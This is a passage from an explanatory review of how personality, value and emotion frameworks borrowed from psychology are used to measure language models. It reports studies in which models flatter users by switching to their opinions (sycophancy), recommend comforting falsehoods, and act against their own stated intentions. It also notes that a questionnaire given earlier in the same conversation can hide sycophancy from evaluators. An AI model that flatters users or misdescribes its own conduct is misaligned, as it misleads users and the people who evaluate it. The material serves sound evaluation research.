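Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested this on 12 instruction-tuned models, from a small Qwen to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model filled in a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation (self-control and goal-directed behaviour). It also did four tasks adapted from experiments on people:

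- *Risk-taking*: the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, when good cards earn points and bad ones lose them.
- *Social bias*: it pairs terms for two social groups, such as typically White and Black names, with words like "good" and "bad".
- *Honesty*: it answers factual questions and states its confidence, then states its confidence again on review. One score compares confidence with accuracy, and another compares the two statements.
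- *Sycophancy*: it answers a moral dilemma that has no correct answer, then sees the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion. The score is how often it switches.

Research on people gives an expected direction for most pairings of trait and task; for example, agreeable people tend to conform more. In the models, about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the human direction, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement with the human direction ranged from 45% for neuroticism to 62% for agreeableness, and no trait was clearly better than chance. Qwen3-235B was the only model that was clearly better than chance, at 82%.

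If answers and behaviour were unrelated, we would expect about 5% of the associations to be significant. The 24% suggests that the answers carried some information about behaviour, unless repeated runs of the same models inflated the count. However, the associations did not follow the human pattern that gives the trait names their meaning.

Han and colleagues also told models to be agreeable. This instruction was easy to detect from the models' questionnaire answers, but mostly could not be detected from their sycophancy scores. Telling models to show self-regulation likewise changed their answers but did not reliably change how many cards they turned over.

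### Broad traits and single acts

Much the same team later argued in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) that people might fail this test too, because a broad human trait rarely correlates above 0.20 with a specific behaviour.

A trait can be real and still predict single acts badly, because each act has many other causes. Suppose a trait correlates at 0.2 with each of many different acts, which have nothing else in common. Any two acts then correlate at 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the trait's correlation with the average of *k* acts is

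0.2√k / √(1 + 0.04(k − 1))

If a trait correlates at 0.2 with a single act, it correlates at 0.71 with the average of 25 different acts, assuming the acts are related only through the trait. Repeating one task doesn't help nearly as much, because the repetitions also share the peculiarities of that task. Four tasks are therefore a weak test of a trait that is supposed to summarise conduct in general.

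Kocielnik and colleagues instead used the *Theory of Planned Behavior*, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen developed to explain particular actions. In this theory, people act on an intention, which depends on their attitude to the action, the social pressure they feel (the *subjective norm*) and how capable they feel of doing it (*perceived behavioural control*). Each questionnaire item specifies a target, an action, a context and a time. A Big Five item might describe the respondent as cautious in general, whereas an item based on this theory would describe turning over cards carefully in this card game.

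In people, intentions measured this way correlate with behaviour at about 0.47, which accounts for 22% of the variance (0.47²), compared with 4% for a correlation of 0.20. But these measures are less general, so a model's stated intention about a card game doesn't help predict how it will respond to a bad poem.

### Intentions compared with the Big Five

The new study used similar versions of the four tasks with 11 models. For each task, Kocielnik and colleagues described two policies, such as relying on independent judgement and deferring when uncertain. The models rated their attitude and intention towards each policy, and the researchers scored how closely the models' behaviour matched it. The researchers did not prompt the models to be consistent.

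The researchers ran each model under 27 combinations of system prompt, temperature and random seed, and calculated the correlation between stated intention and behaviour separately for each model. The correlations therefore show whether a model acts on an intention more when it states that intention more strongly, but not which of two models is more sycophantic.

| Task | Best Big Five trait, same conversation | Planned Behavior, same conversation | Planned Behavior, separate conversations | Planned Behavior, separate conversations with personas |
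|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Sycophancy | 0.06 | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| Honesty | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Implicit bias | −0.03 | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.63 |

Of 88 correlations between Big Five traits and behaviour, only three were significant, and one of those was in the expected direction. Under the new framework, when the questionnaire and the task shared a conversation, the models looked coherent on sycophancy and honesty, and slightly so on risk-taking. The average for these three tasks was 0.40, close to the human figure. The honesty result uses attitude, and the others use intention.

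The coherence on sycophancy disappeared in separate conversations, which are closer to how people use a questionnaire to predict a deployed model's behaviour. Honesty kept most of its correlation, but largely because of three models. Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.3 70B had correlations of at least 0.86, while seven others were at 0.15 or below. Even within one conversation, changing the framework did not make every model coherent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an average correlation of −0.53 across the tasks, so it tended to do the opposite of what it had said.

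Whether the models count as coherent on implicit bias depends on the theory. Models gave more stereotyped answers when they stated a stronger intention to avoid bias. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as agreement with theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. They report that 41 of 77 correlations were significant and in line with theory, including eight negative correlations of this kind. An evaluator checking only whether models do what they say would count those eight as failures.

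The personas were 30 short character descriptions, such as a bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians. They made the models' self-descriptions more stable from one conversation to the next, but models that had lacked coherence across conversations still lacked it.

### When the questionnaire changes the behaviour

The collapse on sycophancy happened because the questionnaire worked rather like an instruction. Models that had not filled in a questionnaire immediately beforehand switched to the user's opinion 55% of the time. They almost never switched after rating the policy of independent judgement, and they switched 43% of the time after rating the policy of deferring.

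A model's ratings of two policies can correlate highly with its behaviour even if its rating of each policy never changes. Suppose a model always rates independent judgement at 6 out of 7 and deferring at 4, then follows the independent policy completely and the deferring one 43% of the time. Its ratings and behaviour rise together, although each takes only two values. To check for this, Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether occasions with a larger gap between the two ratings also had a larger gap in behaviour. For sycophancy the correlation was −0.02. For risk-taking, which initially had the weakest correlation of the three, it rose to 0.46, so that result looks better founded.

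Even the Big Five questionnaire, which mentions none of the tasks, lowered the switching rate to 17%. A safety team that gave a model a personality test and then measured its sycophancy in the same conversation could seriously underestimate how sycophantic it is with users.

The comparison also put the Big Five at a greater disadvantage than the table suggests. Kocielnik and colleagues wanted to test the value of specific questions, so they had each Planned Behavior item name the policy they then scored. Changing the temperature or random seed hardly changed Big Five scores in any repeatable way. When the researchers repeated the questionnaire under the same settings, each trait's two sets of scores correlated at only 0.01 to 0.10, so most of the variation was noise and could not have predicted behaviour.

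When different models are compared, however, those with higher average neuroticism took fewer risks, as theory predicts, and this relationship was stronger than the one between stated intentions and risk-taking. This was one of eight such comparisons across only 11 models, and another significant relationship, between openness and implicit bias, was the opposite of what theory predicts. Still, the better framework may depend on whether an evaluator wants to choose between models or predict when one model will behave differently. Kocielnik and colleagues recommend validating the questionnaire, the task and the conversational setting together.

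### Dimensions drawn from models' own answers

Both frameworks come from research on people. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tried to remove that limitation by using 240 statements about things chat models do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing ambiguous requests. Twenty-five models from 17 developers rated each statement 30 times, always in a new conversation. Contreras then used factor analysis to find five factors in the answers, and kept the 100 statements that clearly belonged to only one of them.

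The table lists the factors. Its last three columns give correlations across the 25 models between the questionnaire scores, people's ratings of the models' replies, and LLM judges' ratings.

| Factor (items kept) | What a high score is meant to describe | Questionnaire and people | Questionnaire and LLM judges | People and LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (29) | Adapts to the user and engages | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
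| Deference (26) | Stays in scope, withholds judgement | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (16) | Is cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (10) | Is original, confident and opinionated | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (19) | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

Contreras checked whether the factors replicated by analysing the first 15 and last 15 runs separately. The similarity of the loadings was at least 0.957 for every factor, where 1 means identical, but both halves came from the same 25 models, so this mainly shows that the answers were repeatable. Contreras also ran a harder check, leaving out one developer at a time. At least 90% of the items stayed with their original factor, but without OpenAI's four models the similarity for Verbosity fell to 0.61.

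The overall fit was poor. The comparative fit index was 0.53 when each item could load on only one factor and 0.65 when items could load on several, below the target of 0.90 that Contreras had set in advance. Five factors therefore leave many of the correlations among the items unexplained. The choice of five was also partly a judgement, because Contreras's planned method suggested 19 factors, many of them small and hard to interpret. Contreras then compared solutions with five to nine factors and chose five.

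None of the 25 correlations between the new factors and the Big Five remained significant after correction for multiple tests. But with only 25 models, a correlation had to reach about 0.59 to remain significant. The largest, between Boldness and extraversion, was 0.53, so the two sets of dimensions could still overlap considerably.

Responsiveness scores may also partly reflect a general tendency to disagree, the kind of response bias that Meyer and colleagues found. Every Responsiveness and Deference item counts towards its factor when a model disagrees with it, and every Guardedness and Boldness item counts when a model agrees. A model loses points for Responsiveness if it agrees that it follows instructions exactly as stated, but also if it agrees with the nearly opposite statement "I treat user instructions as a starting point rather than a fixed specification." Contreras acknowledges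 that a tendency to agree may have inflated the scales' consistency.

### Do the new dimensions predict behaviour?

Contreras also wrote 60 scenario questions on the same topics. Each described a user's request and asked the model which of four replies it would be most likely to give. On matching topics, the models' rankings on the scenarios were almost unrelated to their rankings on the direct statements (an average correlation of −0.07). Choi and colleagues had found a weak match between standard and realistic questionnaires, but Contreras found almost none. An evaluator who reports a model's "self-described caution" therefore has to specify whether the description came from direct statements or scenario choices.

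To measure behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 replies to 20 ordinary requests. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the replies, and three LLM judges rated the full set, though no judge rated models from its own developer. The people's and judges' ratings of the models agreed reasonably well, with an average correlation of 0.51, while the questionnaire's average correlation with the people's ratings was 0.09.

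Guardedness is the clearest case of a model's self-description failing to match how others rated it, because people and judges agreed most about this trait. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

Contreras concludes that borrowed human categories cannot explain the gap between self-report and behaviour. That is probably right for Guardedness, but the test has a jingle problem of its own. People rated each factor using a single statement. For Responsiveness, the statement was about whether the reply addressed the user's specific situation or was generic. Many of the questionnaire items behind that factor are about other things, such as giving brief answers or ending with a follow-up question. The two measures share a name, but a model could answer the questionnaire honestly and still score high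 on one and low on the other.

The questionnaire did best on Verbosity, the trait where its wording most closely matches what people were asked to judge. They judged whether the reply gave more information than the user had asked for, and one of the leading questionnaire items is worded almost the same way. This fits Kocielnik and colleagues' argument that specific questions predict specific behaviour. But the estimate of 0.40 is too uncertain to exclude zero, and self-reported Verbosity barely tracked the number of words in the replies (0.12).

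### Errors that self-reports and LLM judges share

On Responsiveness, questionnaire scores agreed much better with the LLM judges' ratings (0.53) than with people's (0.18). This difference matters because LLM judges are cheap, so a researcher might use them alone to validate a questionnaire.

Suppose that the questionnaire, the judges and the people all partly reflect the same trait, with loadings *a*, *b* and *c*. Suppose also that the questionnaire and the judges share some error, which adds *s* to their correlation. Then

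questionnaire and people: ac = 0.18
judges and people: bc = 0.59
questionnaire and judges: ab + s = 0.53

Dividing the first equation by the second gives *a*/*b* = 0.31, so *ab* = 0.31*b*². Because *b* is at most 1, the trait can account for at most 0.31 of the 0.53, and the shared error must account for at least 0.22. Noise in the people's ratings does not change these limits, because it only lowers *c*, which cancels out.

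With 25 models, however, chance could have produced these correlations without any shared error. Contreras tested an equivalent inequality and could not rule that out. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 was significant on its own (p = 0.04), but would not have been significant after correcting for the testing of five factors. Contreras describes the result as suggestive.

If the error is real, its source is unclear. Adjusting for length, formatting and exclamation marks did not weaken the judges' agreement with the questionnaire, which suggests that they were not just rewarding long or heavily formatted replies. Contreras suspects that training gives models a shared idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like. That idea could influence both how a model describes itself and how a judge rates a reply.

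Adding more LLM judges would not solve the problem, because averaging their ratings does not remove errors they share. High agreement among the judges could make a shared error look like evidence. A better safeguard is to have people rate some of the same replies, and then to check whether the questionnaire agrees with their ratings about as well as with the judges' ratings. Human ratings are also needed to check how the judges interpret a category. The judges' Verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings, so the judges treated verbosity as little more than length.

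### The categories that researchers start from

Contreras chose what the statements were about, then used factor analysis to find the five factors. The statements came from 12 candidate dimensions based on research into AI safety and evaluation, including agreement with users, refusal, hedging, apologising, warmth and creativity. Contreras calls these dimensions scaffolding, and the analysis did rearrange them, since the Responsiveness factor contains items from 11 of the 12. But none of the dimensions covered carelessness, such as inventing references, so the analysis could not have produced a factor for it.

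Replacing the 12 original dimensions with five factors removed sycophancy as a category. Contreras wrote 20 statements about agreeing with users against the model's own judgement, and those that were kept are spread across at least three factors. Agreeing with an opinion that the model rejects counts against Responsiveness. Treating a user's "that's not right" as a claim to evaluate counts against Deference, and caring more about accuracy than agreeableness counts towards Guardedness. From the same answers, an evaluator using the original dimensions would have a sycophancy score for each model, while one using the five factors would not.

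Baines and colleagues started from different questions, studied a single model, and found a different set of four dimensions. Several teams could test how much the starting point matters by independently writing statements, without a shared list of topics, and giving them all to the same models. Factors that appeared in every team's results would depend less on any one team's choice of statements.

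## How the choice of value framework changes what a model seems to value

Personality traits describe how someone usually behaves, while values describe what someone treats as important. Evaluators who report that a model ranks benevolence first, or gives little weight to tradition, take those terms from a list of values that someone drew up. Most of these lists come from research on people and countries.

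### Frameworks for comparing people and countries

The framework that researchers most often apply to language models comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who wanted to compare what people in different countries find important. It has ten values arranged in a circle. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, group them like this:

| Group | Values |
|---|---|
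| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (novelty and excitement), hedonism (pleasure) |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement (success through competence), power (status and control) |
| Conservation | Security (safety and stability), conformity (restraint under social norms), tradition (respect for inherited customs) |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (welfare of close others), universalism (welfare of all people and nature) |

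In Schwartz's circle of values, neighbouring values are compatible and opposite ones conflict, so people who care a lot about power should tend to care less about universalism. The main dispute is about where to divide the circle. Schwartz regards it as continuous, and in 2012 he and his colleagues divided it into 19 values instead of ten. Sorting the values into four broader groups also requires a convention, because hedonism lies between openness and self-enhancement.

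Jonathan Haidt and others developed Moral Foundations Theory to compare moral intuitions across cultures and political groups. They began with five foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) and later added liberty. The theory covers only moral concerns, so it leaves out ambition, pleasure and curiosity. Psychologists disagree about how many foundations there are. Kurt Gray, for example, argues that all moral judgements are based on perceived harm, which would make the foundations different kinds of harm.

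The other two frameworks compare countries. The World Values Survey asks people about religion, politics, work and family, and researchers often use the answers to place countries on two scales, from traditional to secular and from survival to self-expression. Geert Hofstede derived his original dimensions, which include individualism and "masculinity" (roughly, valuing competition over care), from surveys of IBM employees. He later added long-term orientation from Michael Bond's Chinese Value Survey of students. Critics ask whether one company's staff can represent a nation, and whether survey questions mean the same thing in every country. Patterns across countries also may not hold for individuals. Wealthier countries may be more individualist even if wealthier people are not, and Hofstede himself warned against using his questionnaire to compare individuals. Because a language model is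 neither a country nor a citizen of one, it isn't clear what its score on such a dimension would mean.

### One reply coded three ways

In an invented example, a user's brother plans to put his savings into a café and asks for the user's opinion. The user thinks the plan is weak and asks a model what to say. The model answers, "Tell him the truth, but kindly. It's his money, and he needs the facts to decide."

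| Part of the reply | Schwartz's ten values | Moral Foundations | Open list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell him the truth | Benevolence | Care, or possibly fairness | Honesty |
| Do it kindly | Benevolence | Care | Tact |
| Leave the decision to him | Self-direction | Liberty | Respect for autonomy |

Neither of the first two columns has a separate category for honesty. In Schwartz's original questionnaire, "honest" is one of the items that measure benevolence, alongside "helpful", "forgiving" and "loyal". Moral Foundations Theory has no foundation for honesty. The nearest is fairness, whose opposite is cheating, but the user would not be cheating anyone by praising the café. A coder would more likely choose care, because false encouragement could cost the brother his savings.

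Suppose the model had instead answered: "Tell him it's a great plan. He's worked so hard on it." A coder could reasonably label this benevolence and care too. If Model G recommends telling the truth kindly in 90 of 100 such cases, and Model H recommends a kind lie in 90, both could score 100% on benevolence. An open list would give them 90% and 10% on honesty. Neither established framework shows this difference, which is essential for assessing sycophancy.

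The same thing happens in real datasets. *The Staircase of Ethics* (Wu, Sheng et al., 2025) introduces a dilemma about a lost wallet as a conflict between care and honesty. It then labels its dilemmas with Schwartz's values and the moral foundations, neither of which has a category for honesty, so honesty has to be labelled as something else.

### Reading values from what people and models write

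Questionnaires are exposed to the response biases described earlier, so some researchers infer values from ordinary writing instead. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, proposed a method with three steps. One language model breaks a text into short statements that express a value, such as a belief that everyone deserves equal rights. A second model, ValueLlama, judges whether each statement is relevant to a given value and whether it supports or opposes it. If the value is relevant, the statement's score is

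w = probability of "supports" − probability of "opposes"

The writer's score on a value is the average of *w* over the relevant statements.

Ye and colleagues first tried the method on 791 blogs written by people. The values mostly fell into positions like those in Schwartz's circle, although the conservation group was further from the others than the theory predicts. The method agreed very weakly with an older one that counts words associated with each value, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.09 for the four groups of values. Three of these correlations are within about 0.07 of zero, the range normally expected for two unrelated measures with 791 blogs.

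They then used the method, alongside questionnaires, to measure the values of 17 language models under four theories of values. They found signs of response bias in the older tools and judged the scores from free text to be more valid. Hofstede's dimensions predicted the models' safety scores better than Schwartz's values did. Long-term orientation was associated with higher safety scores, and masculinity with lower ones. This doesn't show that models have a national culture, since cautious replies may contain more statements that a coder would classify as long-term orientation.

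All of this depends on whether the coding model can tell the values apart. Chetvergov and colleagues tested this with 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's values. They asked models to pick the value each text expressed, and analysed 20 runs with reliable output. The models' first choice matched the reference label 68.3% of the time, and their top three included it 89.2% of the time. In 50.9% of errors, the model chose a value next to the reference value on Schwartz's circle, twice the share expected if the wrong labels had been shuffled.

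Several errors ran mostly in one direction:

| Reference value and the value it was mistaken for | Error rate | Reverse error |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism read as benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Conformity read as security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition read as conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |
| Stimulation read as hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |

Suppose a model expresses universalism in 50 replies and benevolence in another 50. If we count only the cases where a coder mistakes one of these values for the other, a coder with the error rates in the table would record about 37 replies as universalism and 63 as benevolence. An evaluator would conclude that the model cares more about people close to the user than about humanity, even though the difference came entirely from the coder's errors. The size of the error also depends on which model does the coding. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80% of the universalism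 texts as benevolence.

Some of these errors reflect the framework as well as the coders. Two people labelled every text and chose the same value only 62.4% of the time. Their individual choices matched the reference label in 78.1% of cases, which was better than the average model. The reference labels came from ValueLlama and GPT-4.1-mini, and Chetvergov and colleagues kept only the texts on which both models agreed, about a third of those both had labelled. Everyday writing is therefore probably harder to classify than the test set.

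Confusion between neighbours could also help to produce the circle that researchers hope to find. Let *U* and *B* be the true amounts of universalism and benevolence in people's writing, and assume that they are unrelated and vary equally. If a coder moves 30% of universalism to benevolence, it records

universalism = 0.7U
benevolence = B + 0.3U

These two scores correlate at about 0.29, although *U* and *B* don't correlate at all. The result from the blogs may therefore reflect the writers' values, the coder's tendency to confuse neighbouring labels, or both. Having people code some of the blogs would help separate these explanations.

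A coder also decides how much evidence is enough to assign a value at all. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, collected 588 morals that people in 14 language groups had drawn from summaries of novels, and 392 morals written by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They had the same two models mark which of Schwartz's ten values each moral expressed. GPT-4o found none in 35.9% of the human morals, while Gemini found none in 4.8%. An estimate of how much of human morality falls outside Schwartz's framework would therefore depend heavily on the coder.

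With both coders, the models' own morals almost always fitted the framework. GPT-4o left 2.6% of them unclassified and Gemini left 0.1%. People wrote morals like "Fate always finds you", which is hard to file under any of the ten values. Models tended to write about courage, sacrifice and truth. They also expressed common values such as security and benevolence more often than people did, and rarer ones such as power and hedonism less often. Both coders ranked the differences similarly, so they seem to be a real feature of the models' writing, unless the coders share a bias towards familiar phrasing.

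### Do models have contradictory values?

If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, we expect them to prefer tea to water. Preferences that fit this pattern are called *transitive*. Wu and colleagues report that language models' moral preferences are often not transitive.

GPT-4o wrote dilemmas in five steps of increasing severity, and 3,302 were kept after a check by hand. At each step, nine models chose between two actions. Three language models labelled every action twice, once with a moral foundation and once with a Schwartz value, and the majority label was used. The same choices can therefore be read in either framework.

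Under Moral Foundations, most models ranked care first and loyalty last. Under Schwartz, benevolence came second of ten values, behind universalism. Benevolence concerns people close to us, and "loyal" is one of the items that measure it. The models might therefore seem to disregard personal ties under the first framework and to value them highly under the second.

The evidence of contradiction also changes with the framework. These are the results for one model, GLM-4-Air:

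| Moral Foundations | Rate | Schwartz | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care over sanctity | 66% | Self-direction over conformity | 65% |
| Sanctity over fairness | 58% | Conformity over stimulation | 77% |
| Care over fairness | 54% | Self-direction over stimulation | 20% |

All three rates in the left-hand pattern fit the order care, sanctity, fairness. Wu and colleagues treat the pattern as non-transitive because care and fairness are nearly tied, but it breaks only a stricter rule, that care should beat fairness at least as often as it beats sanctity. The right-hand pattern is a true cycle, since the model chose stimulation over self-direction 80% of the time. So whether the model's choices on the same dilemmas look orderly or contradictory depends on the set of labels.

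Even the true cycle is weak evidence about the model. GLM-4-Air chose self-direction over stimulation 20% of the time, and Claude and Gemini each did so 40% of the time. These round figures suggest that very few dilemmas, perhaps only five, set the two values against each other. Other reported cycles depend on models preferring tradition to conformity. According to the paper's table, models chose tradition over conformity 64% to 73% of the time, but according to its text, they chose conformity over tradition 81% of the time.

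A consistent model could also produce a cycle, because each pair of values is compared in different stories. Suppose it always chooses the action with more at stake. It will pick self-direction over conformity if the choice is between a career and a dress code, conformity over stimulation if between traffic laws and a thrill, and stimulation over self-direction if between a once-in-a-lifetime trip and choosing one's own lunch.

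Wu and colleagues conclude that models lack stable moral principles and instead imitate statistical patterns in context. To support that conclusion, an evaluator would need to keep the story constant while varying only the values at stake, and give people the same dilemmas. The evaluator would also need to check the wording, since Lin describes GPT models whose moral judgements changed when researchers rephrased the instruction "Respond with one word only" as a question. The largest preferences are safer to report because changing a few borderline labels would be unlikely to reverse them. On average, the models chose universalism over power 93% of the time and care over loyalty 81% of the time.

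### Placing models among human survey respondents

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents. The models answered 242 of the survey's questions. To score the answers on Schwartz's values, the researchers had five language models label each question with the values it measured. A respondent's score on a value was the average of their answers to the questions with that label, on a scale from 0 to 1.

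One question asks how important friends are. All five labelling models assigned it to stimulation and conformity, and Zhang and colleagues treated this agreement as a sign of high confidence. Benevolence seems a much better fit. Under this coding, a respondent who calls friends "very important" gets the maximum score for both excitement-seeking and obedience to norms, which belong to opposing parts of the circle.

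The study sorted people into five types. Most of the well-known commercial models were closest to the "Dynamic Challenger", a type that made up 10.5% of people and scored high on stimulation, power and self-direction. Stimulation was the top value for nine of the 12 closed models listed, including GPT-4o. In the moral dilemmas, stimulation came eighth of ten for most models, and GPT-4o was among those tested. But "stimulation" meant different things in the two studies. In the first, it was an average over survey questions that language models had assigned to it. In the dilemmas, it was a label for choices in stories. Combining the two results because they share a name would be an example of the jingle fallacy.

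The scoring may also have created some of the types. Researchers using Schwartz's own questionnaires are supposed to subtract each person's average rating, because the theory concerns priorities and some people rate everything highly. Zhang and colleagues averaged the answers without that correction. One of their types, the "Quiet Conformist" (24.4% of people), scored low on all ten values, as would happen if these people tended to choose the lower end of the scale.

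Their main conclusion is that models' values have "crystallised" into a narrow core outside the normal human range. The closed models were on average 0.98 from the human mean, compared with a human baseline of 0.53. Distances ranged from 0.54 for Doubao 1.5 to 1.51 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.61. These distances are still partly valid if the values are misnamed, because the researchers scored people and models with the same labels. But they would change if different labels gave some questions more weight.

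The narrow range of the models' answers is harder to interpret. Eleven of 21 representative models varied less than any national group did, but each model was one respondent answering repeatedly, and one person asked the same questions many times would also vary less than a whole country. The models also answered each question under 625 combinations of invented circumstances, such as economic pressure or a low social position, while the people answered as themselves. The result is good evidence against using one of these models as a substitute for a varied human population, but weaker evidence that the model has an unusual set of values.

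### Lists built from models' own words

Researchers can try to build a framework from what models write instead of borrowing one. In *Values in the Wild*, an Anthropic study, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) looked for values in real conversations with language models. Researchers doing such studies usually have a model read each reply and name the values in it, then group similar names and label each group.

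For the café reply, the first step might return "honesty", "tact" and "respect for autonomy", which reveals more than "benevolence". The next step, grouping these labels, can lose that detail. "Honesty", "truthfulness" and "candour" clearly belong together, but someone must decide whether to put them with "accuracy" in a group about knowledge or with "kindness" in a group about relationships. If they go with "kindness", a reader who sees only the broad groups is left with something like Schwartz's benevolence. Software can suggest groupings, but no one level of grouping is uniquely correct. In the Anthropic study, Saffron Huang built the hierarchy of values and Kunal Handa contributed to it, so anyone using the broad categories relies partly on their judgement.

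The team behind generative psychometrics has automated more of the process. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, adapted the lexical method that produced the Big Five, starting from text that models have written instead of a dictionary:

1. One model extracts statements that express values.
2. A second model, Kaleido, names the value behind each statement.
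3. An automatic filter removes near-duplicates and keeps whichever name occurs more often.
4. ValueLlama scores new text from 693 "subjects", made by giving 33 models 21 different prompts that each steer them towards certain values.
5. A statistical method related to factor analysis looks for a few dimensions behind the scores.

The five resulting dimensions were social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. All but rationality have rough counterparts in Schwartz's circle. An evaluator using Schwartz's ten values would have had no category for a model's tendency to favour reasons and evidence, which is an important part of what people want from an assistant.

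The labelling models still influence the outcome. Kaleido can only suggest names it was trained to treat as values, so if it labels a correction of a user's error "helpfulness", honesty never enters the list. In one check, three annotators all approved 91% of Kaleido's suggestions, which shows the names were reasonable, but several others might have been too. The starting text also matters. It came from four existing collections, three of them from research on measuring values, where models tend to discuss values openly. Programming sessions might have produced a dimension for thoroughness. Because the 21 prompts told the models what to value, the five dimensions also partly describe how models respond to such instructions. The personality studies with assigned characters had the same problem.

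### Testing whether value labels predict behaviour

Ye and colleagues report that their five dimensions predict models' safety better than Schwartz's values do. They gave models prompts from a safety benchmark, coded the values in the replies, and used those values to predict which of two models was safer on the same benchmark. This is a weak form of criterion validity, because the same refusal to explain how to make a weapon may count both as rule-following in the coding and as a safe reply on the benchmark. A system with a category close to "refuses harmful requests" would do well on this test even if it predicted nothing else.

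In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to give low ratings to survey statements about one of Schwartz's values while leaving their other ratings alone. They then compared how these models judged everyday conflicts from Reddit with the judgements of control models, which had received the same training with unchanged ratings. Training on self-direction, achievement, security, benevolence or universalism shifted the judgements in the expected direction in all three models. Training on power clearly did so in only one model. Training on conformity changed the survey answers but did not clearly shift the judgements in any model.

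For some of Schwartz's values, then, a model's ratings were linked to its judgements in a different setting, which most of the personality questionnaires did not achieve. The link also depended on wording, and was stronger for statements about taking action than for statements about restraint or deference. This may explain why it failed for conformity. The experiment did not include a rival framework, so it cannot show whether Schwartz's way of dividing up values works better than others would.

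A labelling model determined the expected direction of change. In one post, a user who has only just got out of debt refuses to lend a large sum to a struggling friend. The labelling model chose security as the value at stake, so a model trained to give less weight to security would be expected to blame the user more readily. Benevolence would also have been a sensible label, since the friend needs help. The post would then have tested a model trained to give less weight to benevolence, which would be expected to excuse the user more readily.

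## How lists of emotion words shape findings about emotion in models

Evaluators can study a model's values from its choices and writing alone, but an emotion word such as "desperate" suggests a state behind the behaviour. Researchers now look for these states in a model's activations, starting with a list of emotion words. Psychologists disagree about which words belong on such a list, and some doubt that emotions come in fixed kinds at all.

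### Four accounts of what an emotion is

The psychologist Paul Ekman proposed a small set of *basic emotions*, which researchers usually list as joy, anger, fear, sadness, disgust and surprise. On this account, each is a distinct state with biological roots that people everywhere share. *The Discrete Emotions Questionnaire* (2016) cites facial expressions and direct stimulation of animals' brains among the evidence for separate emotions. But the outward signs vary a good deal between people. According to *The Meso-Expression Test (MET)* (2023), sweating, trembling and screaming are each typical of fear in less than a third of individuals.

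James Russell instead placed emotions on two scales, *valence* (how pleasant they are) and *arousal* (how activated the person is). Emotion words then form a rough circle. Excitement is pleasant and activated, serenity is pleasant and quiet, gloom is unpleasant and quiet, and terror is unpleasant and activated. The two scales summarise a large vocabulary, but they don't clearly separate terror from rage.

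Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion has two components, which *A two-tier model of abduction* (2025) calls core affect and emotional categorisation. Core affect is a general feeling that reflects the condition of the body. The brain turns it into a particular emotion by interpreting it with concepts. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* (2026) explains that people learn these concepts from their own past and from their culture. A racing heart might become fear before an exam and excitement before a concert. Studies disagree widely about where in the brain anger, happiness, sadness and disgust are located, and according to *Understanding Emotions* (2021), Barrett concludes that these categories have no specific location.

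Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner collected 2,185 short videos meant to evoke 34 candidate emotions, showed samples to 853 people, and concluded that the viewers' reports of what they felt contained 27 distinct varieties of emotional experience with gradual boundaries between them. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* (2025) describes an objection from Barrett and colleagues, who suggest that the statistical method favours finding the categories the researchers specified in advance.

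Desperation fits differently into each account of emotion. Ekman's list of six emotions omits it, so it would have to count as fear or sadness. On Russell's scales it is unpleasant and activated, close to panic and rage. For Barrett, it depends on how someone interprets an unpleasant feeling. For Cowen and Keltner, it could be a blend of emotions.

### From theories to labels

Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) point out in *GoEmotions* that most collections of emotion-labelled text use slight variations of Ekman's six categories, Russell's two scales, or both. They wanted finer distinctions, so their team, which included Cowen, started from the categories in the video study and revised them over two pilot rounds with human raters. The finished dataset has 58,009 Reddit comments, each labelled with one or more of 27 emotions or as neutral.

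During the pilots, the team removed boredom, doubt, heartbroken, indifference and calmness, because raters either seldom chose them or disagreed about them. They added desire, disappointment, pride, realisation, relief and remorse. These choices are sensible for labelling Reddit comments, where few people say they are calm. But a researcher who used the list to study a chatbot would have no label for calmness or desperation.

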